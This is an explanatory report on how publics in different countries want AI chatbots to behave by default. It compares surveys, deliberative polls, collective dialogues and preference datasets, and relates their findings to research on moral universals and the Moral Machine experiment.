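# How publics in different countries agree and differ on what AI should do

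## How people in many countries have been asked what AI should do

An AI chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The company that builds the model decides much of how the chatbot behaves, such as whether it will tell a crude joke, whose statistics it cites, and how it responds when someone asks if God exists. Users can often change this behavior by asking, and so can businesses that put the model into their own products. The default behavior is what the chatbot does when neither has asked for anything else. One company's model may serve users on every continent, so a default chosen in one office can affect people in both Lagos and Berlin.

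Since about 2023, AI companies, universities and civic organizations have tried to find out how ordinary people in different countries want AI to behave by default. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on one such attempt, argues that no single institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. These efforts are a small part of polling on AI. Most large international polls concern AI's role in society. For example, the surveys from more than 30 countries compiled in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) track optimism about AI and trust in governments to regulate it. Those attitudes don't show how people want a chatbot to behave, such as whether it should tell jokes about priests.

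### One joke, several questions

Suppose a man writing a wedding speech asks a chatbot for a joke about the priest. Researchers can use three kinds of question to learn how people would like the chatbot to respond. They can ask whether AI should be allowed to produce content that might offend believers. They can ask people to choose a rule, such as whether a chatbot with a joking persona should be free to touch on topics that some people find offensive or should stay inoffensive unless the user chooses otherwise. Or they can show people four replies (a sharp joke, a gentle one, a refusal, and a question about how devout the guests are) and ask which is best, without mentioning any principle.

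The same woman could say no to the permission question, accept the rule as long as users know what they are getting, and then pick the gentle joke, all without contradicting herself. She would think of the worst thing a machine might produce when she read the permission question, and of a wedding when she read the four replies. So when two studies seem to disagree about a country, the first thing to check is how they worded their questions.

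### Opinion surveys

In an opinion survey, many people answer the same fixed questions once, without preparation, and the result is a percentage for each country. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, surveyed people in 33 countries in October 2024 through the polling firm YouGov and its partners. Angele Latham, in an article on the think tank's website, put the total at over 52,000 respondents, or nearly 1,600 per country. Respondents said whether people should be allowed to criticize the government, offend religion, offend minority groups, support homosexual relationships or insult the national flag.

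The 2024 survey also had new questions on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or video. Jacob Mchangama, the think tank's director, describes them in *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, published by FIRE, an American free-speech group. Some cover the same topics as the earlier questions but ask whether AI should be allowed to generate the content, such as material that offends religious beliefs or insults the flag. Asking both versions distinguishes tolerance for a statement from tolerance for an AI that will write it on request.

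A survey of 1,600 randomly chosen people in a country gives percentages accurate to within about two and a half points. That is enough to compare countries, as long as the sample is sound and the question means the same thing in each language. But knowing what percentage of people would forbid a chatbot from doing something gives a developer little idea of what it should do instead.

### Deliberative polls

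Ordinary polls are often criticized for asking people about a subject before they have thought about it. James Fishkin of Stanford University devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to address this. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the steps. A random, representative sample answers a questionnaire. Participants read balanced briefing materials, then spend a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts who disagree with one another. At the end, they answer the same questionnaire again. The lab treats the change in their answers as evidence of what the whole public would conclude if it had the same chance to learn about and debate the issues.

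Meta, the owner of Facebook, has run two of these exercises on generative AI with the lab, under the name Community Forum. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 forum, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States weighed 38 proposals about chatbots, each presented with arguments for and against. The groups met by video on a platform that managed the speaking queue, prompted silent members to speak and intervened when someone was uncivil. Another 1,108 people filled in both questionnaires without deliberating, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the discussions from other influences on opinion during that time.

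Some of the proposals differ by a single condition. One would have chatbots draw on the views of the user's national organizations regardless of those organizations' human rights records, and another would do the same except where those views conflict with fundamental rights. The difference in support between the two measures how much the condition matters to people, which a single yes-or-no question cannot do.

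This design makes it hard to compare countries. Chang and colleagues describe the forum as four independent deliberations. YouGov recruited each national sample separately, and Brazilians talked only with Brazilians, in Portuguese. If Germans and Brazilians disagree more after the weekend than before it, the cause may be national culture, or the German groups may have heard different arguments. The final answers also come from people who were informed at the event, unlike the wider public. Those answers can help a company learn what its users would endorse on reflection, but the answers people gave before the discussion would probably be better for predicting complaints.

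Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* covers a further 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They considered nineteen proposals about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, according to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from Stanford CDDRL, the research center that houses the lab. Because the earlier forum used different proposals, the results of the two forums can't be combined into one comparison of nine countries.

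### Collective dialogues

Participants in a collective dialogue write the answers they vote on. A moderator might ask what a chatbot should do when someone wants a joke about religion. Each person types an answer and then votes on other people's answers, either by agreeing or disagreeing with one or by picking the better of two. Remesh, the platform behind many of these exercises, collects far too many answers for everyone to vote on them all, so it estimates the missing votes from the pattern of votes people did cast, a technique known as matrix completion (*Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, 2023). *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), an account of the same method used with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, explains that the software then computes the percentage of each segment of participants that agrees with each answer. A segment can be a country,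 and a figure such as "71 percent of Indian participants agree" would then be based partly on estimated votes.

The largest program of this kind on AI is *Global Dialogues*, run by the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works to bring public input into AI development. The program recruits participants through Prolific, a service that finds people for online research, and uses Remesh for sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. Every round repeats some questions to track change, and AI companies, governments and other partners can submit their own. The program is not connected to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other bodies that the United Nations held in Geneva in July 2026.

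These dialogues include people from many countries, but few from each. The Collective Intelligence Project reported that one round had 1,000 participants from around 70 countries, an average of about 14 per country. Even a random sample of 14 has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way, and pooling rounds helps only with questions that were repeated. A dialogue of this size can turn up ideas that no pollster would have listed and show which of them have support across a worldwide group, but it cannot establish what people in a single country, such as Peru, think.

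### Preference datasets

A preference dataset records which of several AI replies people chose. Developers use these datasets to train models to give the kinds of replies people prefer, and researchers use them to study how preferences differ.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, designed their survey to compare countries. YouGov recruited 15,000 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four replies to each. The researchers wrote three of the replies to differ in values. For some prompts, one leaned toward tradition and religion, one toward secular reasoning, and one sat between them. The fourth was the standard output of a Meta model. Each participant's position on the traditional-secular scale is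 their average score across prompts, with 1 for the secular reply, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional one. Apart from translation, the prompts and replies were the same in every country, so the researchers can compare the spread of positions within each country as well as national averages. The team, most of it at Meta, also released a separate dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

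The method depends on which replies people are offered. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. If all the replies are secular, a believer who wanted a religious reply can only pick the best of them, and that wish will not appear in the data.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, to write their own prompts, some about anything they liked and others about their values or something controversial where they live. Up to four models replied live, and participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They had already rated how important various qualities are in an AI and written their own instructions for one, so researchers can compare what people say they want with how they rate replies. Because participants chose their own topics,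 people in Chile and Kenya may have asked about quite different things, and a gap between their scores may reflect the topics.

OpenAI asked about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to rank four replies to each of several prompts it had selected, and to explain their rankings. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, so the other 18 countries averaged fewer than 40 each. OpenAI acknowledged that participants judged behaviors in isolation. Someone might rank an erotic reply highly without having to consider that children use the same system.

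### The main exercises side by side

Most claims about global opinion rest on the multi-country exercises listed in the table. The Collective Intelligence Project, which sponsors Global Dialogues, gives conflicting figures for its size. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports more than 6,000 people over seven rounds, while *Democracy and AI*, its review of the same year, reports over 10,000 in six.

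| Exercise and sponsor | Date | Countries | People | Type of question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-speech survey, The Future of Free Speech | October 2024 | 33 | Over 52,000 | Should this be allowed? | The Future of Free Speech; Latham |
| Community Forum, Meta | October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545, plus 1,108 controls | Which rules should chatbots follow? | Chang and colleagues |
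| Community Forum, Meta | October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887, plus about 1,000 controls | Which rules should AI agents follow? | Meta; Stanford CDDRL |
| Global Dialogues, Collective Intelligence Project | 2025 | About 70 | Over 6,000 or over 10,000 | Open questions with voting, plus fixed questions | Collective Intelligence Project |
| PRISM, University of Oxford and partners | November–December 2023 | 75 (by birth) | 1,500 | How good is each reply to your own prompt? | Kirk and colleagues |
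| Community Alignment survey, Meta | Published 2025 | Brazil, France, India, Italy, US | 15,000 | Which of these four replies do you prefer? | Zhang and colleagues |
| Collective alignment survey, OpenAI | Published August 2025 | 19 (by residence) | About 1,000 | Rank these four replies and explain why | OpenAI |

### What it means for two countries to agree

Agreement across countries, or convergence, can mean three things, and two countries may converge in one sense but not in another. For example, citizens of two invented countries, Aland and Boria, vote on three rules for chatbots. In both countries, 90 percent support "get the facts right" and 60 percent support "avoid offending religion". The third rule, "do what the user asks", has 75 percent support in Aland and 55 percent in Boria.

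Every rule has majority support in both countries, but Alanders rank the user's wishes above religious feeling, while Borians rank them below it. This difference matters when the rules conflict, as they do when the man with the wedding speech asks for his joke. A company that followed the rankings would have the chatbot write the joke in Aland and tone it down in Boria.

The spread of answers can differ even when the percentages match. Suppose people had scored the rule about religion from 0 to 10. In Aland, the 60 percent in favor all give it a 6 and the rest give it a 4. In Boria, the supporters give it an 8 and the opponents a 1. The average is 5.2 in both countries, but Borians disagree much more strongly than Alanders, who hardly care either way. Two countries can also have the same spread with no majority in either, if both are evenly split.

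Reports that publics "agree" are usually based on the majority answer, which is easier to measure than how people rank proposals or how widely their opinions are spread. To compare rankings, researchers need the same people to judge several proposals, as in the Community Forums. To compare spreads, they need many people per country and questions that allow more than a yes or no. The survey by Zhang and colleagues meets both of these requirements, but a single round of Global Dialogues does not.

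Four competing explanations could account for the patterns in these data, and each may be right about some questions and wrong about others. The first is that people everywhere want much the same things from a machine that informs and advises them, and countries differ mainly in emphasis. The second is that national cultures differ in what they hold sacred, proper or dangerous, so a default that suits one society will be wrong for another. The third is that most disagreement is within countries rather than between them, so a national average describes few individuals. The fourth is that the measurements are misleading, because the choice of participants, the translation of questions and local habits of answering can create differences between countries or hide real ones.

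## The view that publics broadly want the same things

The best argument that people everywhere want the same things from a chatbot is that accurate answers help with almost any goal, so people with very different values have the same reason to want them. A woman in Lagos and a man in Berlin who ask how much paracetamol to give a feverish child both intend to act on the answer. If the dose is wrong, the chatbot has failed them both, whatever their religion or politics.

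The argument about children relies less on usefulness and more on the assumption that adults in every society think they should protect the young, a claim studied in research on universal morals. If both arguments are right, publics may still differ in how strongly they hold these two norms and what exceptions they allow. But there should be no country where most people reject accuracy or don't care whether a chatbot harms children.

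### Accuracy

People ask for accuracy even when nobody suggests it to them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed the instructions for an AI that the 1,500 PRISM participants had written in their own words, and sorted the requests into about fifty values. Truthfulness was the most common, requested by 49 percent of participants, followed by a mixture of helpfulness, friendliness and care at 23 percent. None of the 729 people who mentioned truthfulness opposed it or had mixed feelings. By comparison, a third of the 229 people who mentioned how humanlike an AI should be didn't want it to seem human.

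The half who didn't mention truthfulness may want it too, since they wrote only a few sentences and people often leave out what they take for granted. The percentages are approximate, because two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately. Still, truthfulness led every other value by enough to show that it was the top priority of the group as a whole.

It is less certain that truthfulness comes first in each country. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale compared cultural regions while controlling for characteristics such as age and education. Latin Americans were about 13 percentage points less likely to ask for truthfulness, though over a third would still ask for it. People with a graduate degree were 11 points more likely to ask for it, a gap almost as large. People in Germanic Europe were 21 points more likely to want prudence, which includes admitting uncertainty and asking clarifying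 questions. People in the Nordic countries were 19 points more likely to want an AI that adapts to the user or the situation. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. They tested many values and characteristics without predicting any results, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

People mean different things by truth, which is a bigger problem for the argument. Most participants asked only for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted the chatbot to present all sides and let them decide, and others wanted it to follow expert consensus or cite reliable sources. A smaller group mentioned peer review or fact-checking. Some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. PRISM recruited only English speakers, so these differences appeared even without translation.

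All of these people could accept the same answer about the boiling point of water, but they might not agree on one about the safety of a vaccine, since one would want the view of health agencies and another would want to hear from the agencies' critics. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also read 50 of the PRISM conversations and found a user who considered correct information about COVID vaccines propaganda. In two other conversations, the user picked the reply with the most errors, which people can do even when they sincerely want the truth.

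Publics also differ over whom a chatbot should trust. Participants in Meta's 2023 Community Forum considered three kinds of source: peer-reviewed science or the major press, globally recognized bodies such as the World Health Organization, and organizations in the user's own country. After deliberation, majorities in all four countries approved of all three. But Chang and colleagues report that 84 percent of Germans approved of science and the press, and only 51 percent approved of national organizations. Brazilians approved of the two about equally, at 68 and 69 percent. If a country's health ministry contradicted the medical journals, a developer would have reason to follow the journals for German users but no clear guidance for Brazilian users.

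### Safety for children

In the Global Dialogues of 2025, 87.4 percent of participants feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 73.1 percent supported actively discouraging attachment, but 80.7 percent saw AI as a valuable educational tool. The Collective Intelligence Project sums this up as people wanting a tutor for children rather than a friend. More participants shared the fear than supported the remedy, so some who worry about dependency apparently don't want chatbots to discourage it.

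These figures pool all the countries, but they still limit how many countries could have a majority who disagree. Suppose a round has 1,000 participants, 14 from each of about 70 countries. If 87.4 percent share the fear, 126 people don't. A majority of 14 is eight, so those 126 people could be a majority in at most 15 countries. By the same calculation, if 73.1 percent would discourage attachment, the rest could be a majority in up to 33 countries. So most people in most of the national samples probably share the fear, but support for discouraging attachment may not be as widespread. The pooled figures don't show how high each country ranks child safety among other priorities.

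The other studies include some evidence on children. PRISM participants often wrote, without being asked about children, that an AI should be age-appropriate when children might use it. None of the 38 proposals in Meta's 2023 forum concerned children, but participants were asked whether chatbots would make students lose the ability to think critically. After deliberation, majorities in all four countries thought so, from 53 percent in Brazil to 65 percent in Spain. That is a shared worry about young people's learning, although students can be adults and the question didn't cover what a chatbot should do about it.

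People are more accepting of AI companions for adults. In the Global Dialogues, 54 percent found them acceptable for lonely people, and parents were more likely than non-parents to use them themselves. Zarinah Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, reports that 36 percent of participants in one round had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Participants from Arabic-speaking regions categorically rejected the idea that AI could be conscious, while those from Southern Europe were open to it. This difference in beliefs could affect what people want from a chatbot, since someone who finds machine consciousness absurd may not want a chatbot to talk about its feelings.

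### What four countries wanted in 2023

Meta's 2023 forum provides a broader test because 336 to 414 people in each country deliberated on the same proposals. The table shows the percentage who supported each proposal after deliberation, based on figures from Chang and colleagues. The gap is the difference in percentage points between the most and least supportive countries.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US | Gap before | Gap after |
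|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite only peer-reviewed science or major press | 68 | 84 | 71 | 65 | 24 | 19 |
| Rely on globally recognized authorities | 77 | 84 | 83 | 65 | 19 | 19 |
| Rely on the user's national organizations | 69 | 51 | 61 | 59 | 25 | 18 |
| Draw on national organizations' views, whatever their human rights record | 44 | 30 | 34 | 39 | 25 | 14 |
| Draw on those views unless they conflict with human rights or marginalize groups | 61 | 70 | 68 | 62 | 8 | 9 |
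| Draw on perspectives from the country where the chatbot was made | 77 | 51 | 48 | 58 | 34 | 30 |
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 30 | 25 | 38 | 34 | 11 | 13 |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 83 | 81 | 88 | 78 | 11 | 10 |
| Use the user's online activity to personalize replies | 65 | 32 | 59 | 43 | 37 | 33 |
| Use online activity with the user's permission | 83 | 58 | 80 | 71 | 25 | 25 |
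| Information chatbots should be predictable | 76 | 75 | 75 | 76 | 8 | 1 |
| Amusement chatbots should be edgy | 49 | 48 | 56 | 49 | 10 | 8 |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 73 | 66 | 66 | 67 | 8 | 8 |
| A joking persona may offend some people | 46 | 45 | 49 | 53 | 15 | 8 |
| An assistant may offend some people | 37 | 33 | 41 | 38 | 12 | 7 |
| Entertainment personas should answer only within their role | 48 | 49 | 56 | 58 | 2 | 10 |
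| Task-based chatbots should answer only within their task | 52 | 59 | 62 | 68 | 11 | 16 |
| Be as humanlike as possible without telling the user | 24 | 15 | 19 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 63 | 58 | 62 | 52 | 7 | 12 |
| Respond to the user's emotional cues if the user knows | 68 | 76 | 69 | 61 | 12 | 15 |
| Draw out the user's deepest feelings if the user knows | 71 | 56 | 66 | 56 | 8 | 15 |
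| Offer friendly companionship only, no romance | 78 | 78 | 77 | 73 | 10 | 5 |
| Allow any use, romance included, if the user is informed | 38 | 37 | 37 | 37 | 12 | 1 |
| Allow any use within the law, informed or not | 64 | 47 | 48 | 42 | 19 | 22 |
| Help with a human relationship without the other person knowing | 29 | 18 | 19 | 26 | 19 | 11 |

For 26 of the forum's questions, Chang and colleagues give average ratings from 0 to 10 and the percentages for and against. The same side had a majority in all four countries on 12 of these questions before deliberation and on 16 afterward. Majorities in different countries took opposite sides on only one question, about using people's online activity to personalize replies, which 65 percent of Brazilians supported and 50.1 percent of Germans opposed. The margin of error is about five points, so the German majority is uncertain.

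The four countries agreed most closely on what they liked least. The same three of the 26 ideas had the lowest average ratings in every country, in the same order. The lowest was a chatbot that is as humanlike as possible without telling the user, followed by someone using a chatbot in a relationship without the other person knowing, and then a chatbot that uses past conversations without telling the user. All three involve keeping someone uninformed. Two ideas were among the top three in every country: using past conversations when the user knows and can delete them, and limiting chatbots to friendly companionship. This is good evidence for shared priorities, at least in these four countries.

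Honesty about what the chatbot is and does may therefore be as strong a candidate for a common norm as accuracy. On another question, at most 5 percent of respondents in any country thought a chatbot didn't need to tell users it's a bot. Respondents disagreed about how often it should tell them. In Brazil, 27 percent wanted a reminder with every reply, compared with 6 percent in Spain.

Publics in different countries sometimes seem to share a norm but differ in how strongly they hold it. A proposal to let chatbots draw on national organizations regardless of their human rights records failed to win a majority anywhere. Adding an exception for views that violate human rights or marginalize groups produced a majority everywhere, but it raised support by 40 points in Germany and only 18 in Brazil.

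The four publics were also divided in similar ways on how freely people should be able to use chatbots. About 37 percent in each country supported letting informed users do as they like with a chatbot, including having a romantic relationship with it. Between 43 and 51 percent were opposed, and the rest were in the middle or didn't know. Neither side had a clear majority, so a company can't settle the question by following one.

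### Whether discussion brings countries closer

If people in different countries want basically the same things, their answers should become more similar as they learn about the issues and discuss them. Broxmeyer (2024), writing for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, reported that participants' views had often moved toward consensus. But views can converge within a country without converging across countries.

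The countries' average ratings moved only slightly closer together after discussion. The gap between the highest and lowest national averages shrank on 17 of the 26 questions and grew on 9, and the average gap fell from 1.05 points to 0.97. In the control groups, which answered 25 of the same questions, the average gap rose from 0.85 to 0.89. Discussion may have had a small effect, but the deliberators' national averages still ended up further apart than the control groups'.

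Percentages can make agreement seem to grow faster than it does. Before deliberation, 63 percent of Germans agreed that information chatbots should be predictable, compared with 71 percent of Americans. Afterward, the four countries were within one point of each other, but the gap between their average ratings had narrowed only from 0.48 to 0.46. The share of Germans who said they didn't know fell from 14 to 3 percent. Most of the apparent convergence came from people forming an opinion, rather than from people with opposing opinions moving closer.

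The question about informed users and romance is a better example of countries converging. The gap in average ratings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 among deliberators and rose slightly among the controls. German deliberators moved most, but they had started more than a point below the German control group, so they may partly have been returning to a more typical German view.

The countries moved apart on some proposals. Support for letting chatbots draw out users' deepest feelings rose by about eight points in Brazil and Spain and hardly changed in Germany or the United States. The control groups also moved apart on this question, so the discussions may not have been the main cause. Where discussion did have an effect, it could move countries closer together or further apart. The shared briefing arguments could also produce some agreement that wouldn't arise in ordinary public debate.

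Meta's 2024 forum extended the method to India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford CDDRL's summary pools the five countries, and the results resemble those of the first forum. Participants preferred AI agents that let users actively choose what the agent remembers. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing something and to be open about the tasks they had carried out. They were also more willing to accept AI help with a relationship if the other person knew about it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement, *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, reports support for humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues. These results suggest that the preference for disclosure extends well beyond Europe and the Americas, but a pooled summary can't show that each of the five publics had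 the same priorities.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports national figures from this forum on whether people thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. Before deliberation, the share who thought so ranged from 63 percent in South Africa to 77 percent in Nigeria. Afterward, it ranged from 64 to 89 percent. The gap grew from about 15 points to 25 because opinion became much more favorable in four countries and barely moved in South Africa. This question measures optimism about AI rather than preferences about its behavior, but here too people in different countries moved further apart after discussing the same subject.

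People in different countries can agree that AI should behave differently in different places, which weakens the case for a uniform chatbot. Meta reports that participants in the 2024 forum supported culturally or regionally tailored agents more than standardized ones. In November 2025, Stanford and several companies held a further deliberative poll of 503 people in India and the United States. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that both publics again preferred culturally tailored agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* adds that participants wanted agents to ask users about their norms instead of making assumptions.

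### Agreement with a company's rules

OpenAI's 2025 survey measured how far people agree with the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI had a model rank the survey's replies using the Spec, and its rankings matched participants' preferences about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was highest on honesty, humility and fairness, which fits the requests in PRISM for truthfulness and admissions of uncertainty. Agreement was lower on political, sexual and conspiracy content.

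We can infer little from this result about how much countries agree with each other. Suppose majorities in two invented countries, Aland and Boria, choose between two replies to each of 100 prompts, and each majority agrees with the Model Spec on 80. Both countries score 80 percent whether they depart from the Spec on the same 20 prompts, and so agree with each other on all 100, or depart from it on entirely different prompts, and so agree on only 60.

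Pooling the responses can also hide differences between countries. Americans make up about a third of the sample, so if they agreed with the Model Spec 90 percent of the time and everyone else 75 percent, the overall figure would still be 80 percent. OpenAI has released data from the survey, but the average country sample outside the United States is too small to measure agreement reliably. Even 40 randomly chosen people would give a percentage accurate only to within about 15 points.

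The ranking model may also make errors. It has to interpret general rules and apply them to particular replies, so a mismatch could mean that people reject a rule or that the model misapplied it. On politics, sex and conspiracy theories, the pooled score can't show whether the disagreement is between countries or within each of them.

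## What research on universal morals says about claims of global agreement

Anthropologists and psychologists have compared moral judgments in many societies, including small farming and herding communities that online polls about AI rarely reach. If people everywhere approve of some behavior, it is tempting to conclude that they all want AI to behave that way too. That conclusion needs two premises:

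1. People everywhere approve of the behavior in other people.
2. People who approve of it in a person also want it from a machine.

Most research on moral universals tests only the first.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the theory of morality-as-cooperation, which holds that moral rules solve problems that come up when people can gain by working together. For example, two farmers can both bring in more grain if each helps with the other's harvest, but the one who gets help first may then stay home. A rule that people must return favors solves this. The theory uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to identify seven kinds of cooperative behavior. It implies that every society will consider them good, except when one of them gets in the way of a larger form of cooperation.

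The researchers looked for counterexamples in an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of societies, mostly by people who have lived in them. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms in a sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world. Coders recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviors as morally good or bad. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favorable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired people for stealing openly because it showed dominance.

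| Behavior | Problem it solves | Societies with evidence of approval (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | Disputes over who keeps something | 54 |
| Helping family | Sharing resources among relatives | 47 |
| Helping one's group | Acting together for mutual benefit | 44 |
| Returning favors and injuries | People who take without giving | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | Conflicts that one side can end by giving way | 35 |
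| Being brave | Conflicts that a show of strength can settle | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | Disputes over something that people can share | 9 |

A moral universal is a judgment found in all, or nearly all, societies studied. Only respect for property comes close to meeting that standard, though the study found no society that condemned any of the seven values. Some values may simply have gone unrecorded, since societies with more text in the archive also had more of the seven. Fairness is rare partly because the researchers didn't count general praise for sharing. In 2024, Alfano, Cheong and Curry extended the search to 256 societies, using software that counts words associated with each value, and again found most of the seven in most societies. Counting words covers more text than human reading does, but it is a cruder guide to what a society approves of.

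The coding rules made favorable judgments easy to find, because even a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Two of the study's authors coded every paragraph, and a third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, checked those that seemed relevant. The coders agreed only moderately overall and poorly on fairness, and they settled their differences by discussion. They disagreed only about whether a value was present, and never about whether a paragraph approved or disapproved of it. Better coding would therefore probably change the counts more than the finding that almost no paragraphs condemned these values.

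It's harder to know how many people in each society held these values. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the study, mentions anarchists who would reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues reply that such views are outliers. But an ethnographer who writes that the Bemba respect their elders doesn't say how many Bemba disagree. The study supports the claim that societies rarely if ever condemn these behaviors as such. Curry has made a stronger claim, that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code", according to Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*.

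The seven values also fit poorly with what people ask of AI. Truthfulness, the trait people request most often, isn't among them, and Curry and colleagues leave open whether their theory can explain honesty. The values cover protecting children only partly. The codebook's examples of helping family include being a loving mother or a protective father, but approval of parents who protect their own children doesn't establish a duty to protect other people's children, which is the duty a company would have.

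### A shared ranking of values

Honesty appears in research on how people rank their values. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared how people rated values as guiding principles in their own lives. They grouped the values into ten types. Benevolence, which includes honesty, helpfulness and loyalty, came first on average. Self-direction and universalism, which includes equality and social justice, came next. Power, which includes wealth, came last.

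This is strong convergence in the second sense, the same ranking of priorities. The researchers correlated each country's ratings with the average of the others, so a correlation of 1 would mean an identical pattern. In 13 countries with representative or nearly representative samples, the correlation averaged 0.92 and was lowest in Chile, at 0.80. The pattern was similar for teachers in 56 countries and students in 54.

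The main exception was sub-Saharan Africa. Black African teachers and students rated conformity highest and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did much the same. Answers in some of these samples were less reliable, but this different ranking appeared consistently. It couldn't have appeared in the 13 better samples, because the only one from sub-Saharan Africa was of employed white people in Midrand, South Africa. Their ratings matched the international average more closely than any other sample's.

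Groups whose rankings closely match can still disagree. The average ratings of teachers and students correlated at 0.93, but the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten types. And someone who values honesty as a principle for living may still want a chatbot to be gentle about a bad poem.

### Whether intentions matter

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested whether people everywhere judge a wrong more harshly when it is intentional, a principle many psychologists had considered universal. They told short stories to 322 people in Los Angeles, a rural Ukrainian community and eight small-scale societies. In one story, a man takes someone else's bag, either on purpose or because he thinks it is his own. Other stories involved hitting someone, poisoning a well and breaking a food taboo.

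Overall, the odds that people judged an act one point more harshly on a five-point scale were about five times as high when the person who did it had an intention or motive to do wrong. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian community. It was not statistically significant overall among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa, in Fiji, a region where some communities have norms against speculating about other people's reasons. With only about 32 people per society, the study could have missed a small effect.

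People who ignore intentions in one kind of case may consider them in another. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes how people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. These people still distinguish deliberate from accidental wrongs, including in cases of incest. They separate blame from the act's effects on society.

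A rule can be widespread even where people differ on what excuses breaking it. If a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose for a child's medicine, people in different places would agree that it should have given the right one. But people in some places may care a great deal about whether the company was deceptive or just made a mistake, while people in others may care mainly about what happened to the child.

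### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to compare moral preferences about machines across countries. The researchers built a website in ten languages that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Visitors chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve, and each option would kill a different group. About 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million choices. The researchers varied who was in each group to estimate how much each characteristic of the victims affected people's choices.

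The table lists the nine preferences from strongest to weakest. The researchers found three clusters of countries, each with similar preferences within it. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

| Preference for sparing | Strength worldwide | Differences between clusters |
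|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Strong | Much weaker in the Southern cluster |
| More people over fewer | Strong | Differs in strength |
| The young over the old | Strong | Much weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | Moderate | About the same |
| People of higher status | Weaker but clear | Much weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
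| The fit over the less fit | Weaker but clear | Strong in the Southern cluster |
| Women over men | Weaker but clear | Strong in the Southern cluster |
| Pedestrians over passengers | Weak | About the same |
| Whoever is safe if the car stays on course | Very weak | Differs in strength |

The young were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than the old, which means people spared the younger group about three times in four. The clusters differ mainly in how strong the preferences are, so a weaker preference for the young in the Eastern cluster doesn't mean that people there would rather save the old. The clustering method also puts all nine preferences on a common scale, so small differences between countries count as much as large ones.

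The participants chose to visit the website, and most were male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the population's age, sex, income and education, only the weak preference about pedestrians and passengers changed direction or rank. But reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who seek out such a website and people who don't.

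The design is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to derive rules from the results. In every scenario, someone was certain to die, and the car could always identify who was a child and who was a doctor. Visitors also had to choose which of two groups to save, so they couldn't say that a car should ignore age. In 2017, a German ethics commission had proposed prohibiting distinctions based on personal features, including age. Someone could agree with the commission and still save the child when forced to choose. Awad and colleagues add in their manuscript that preferences may change once self-driving cars have killed identifiable people.

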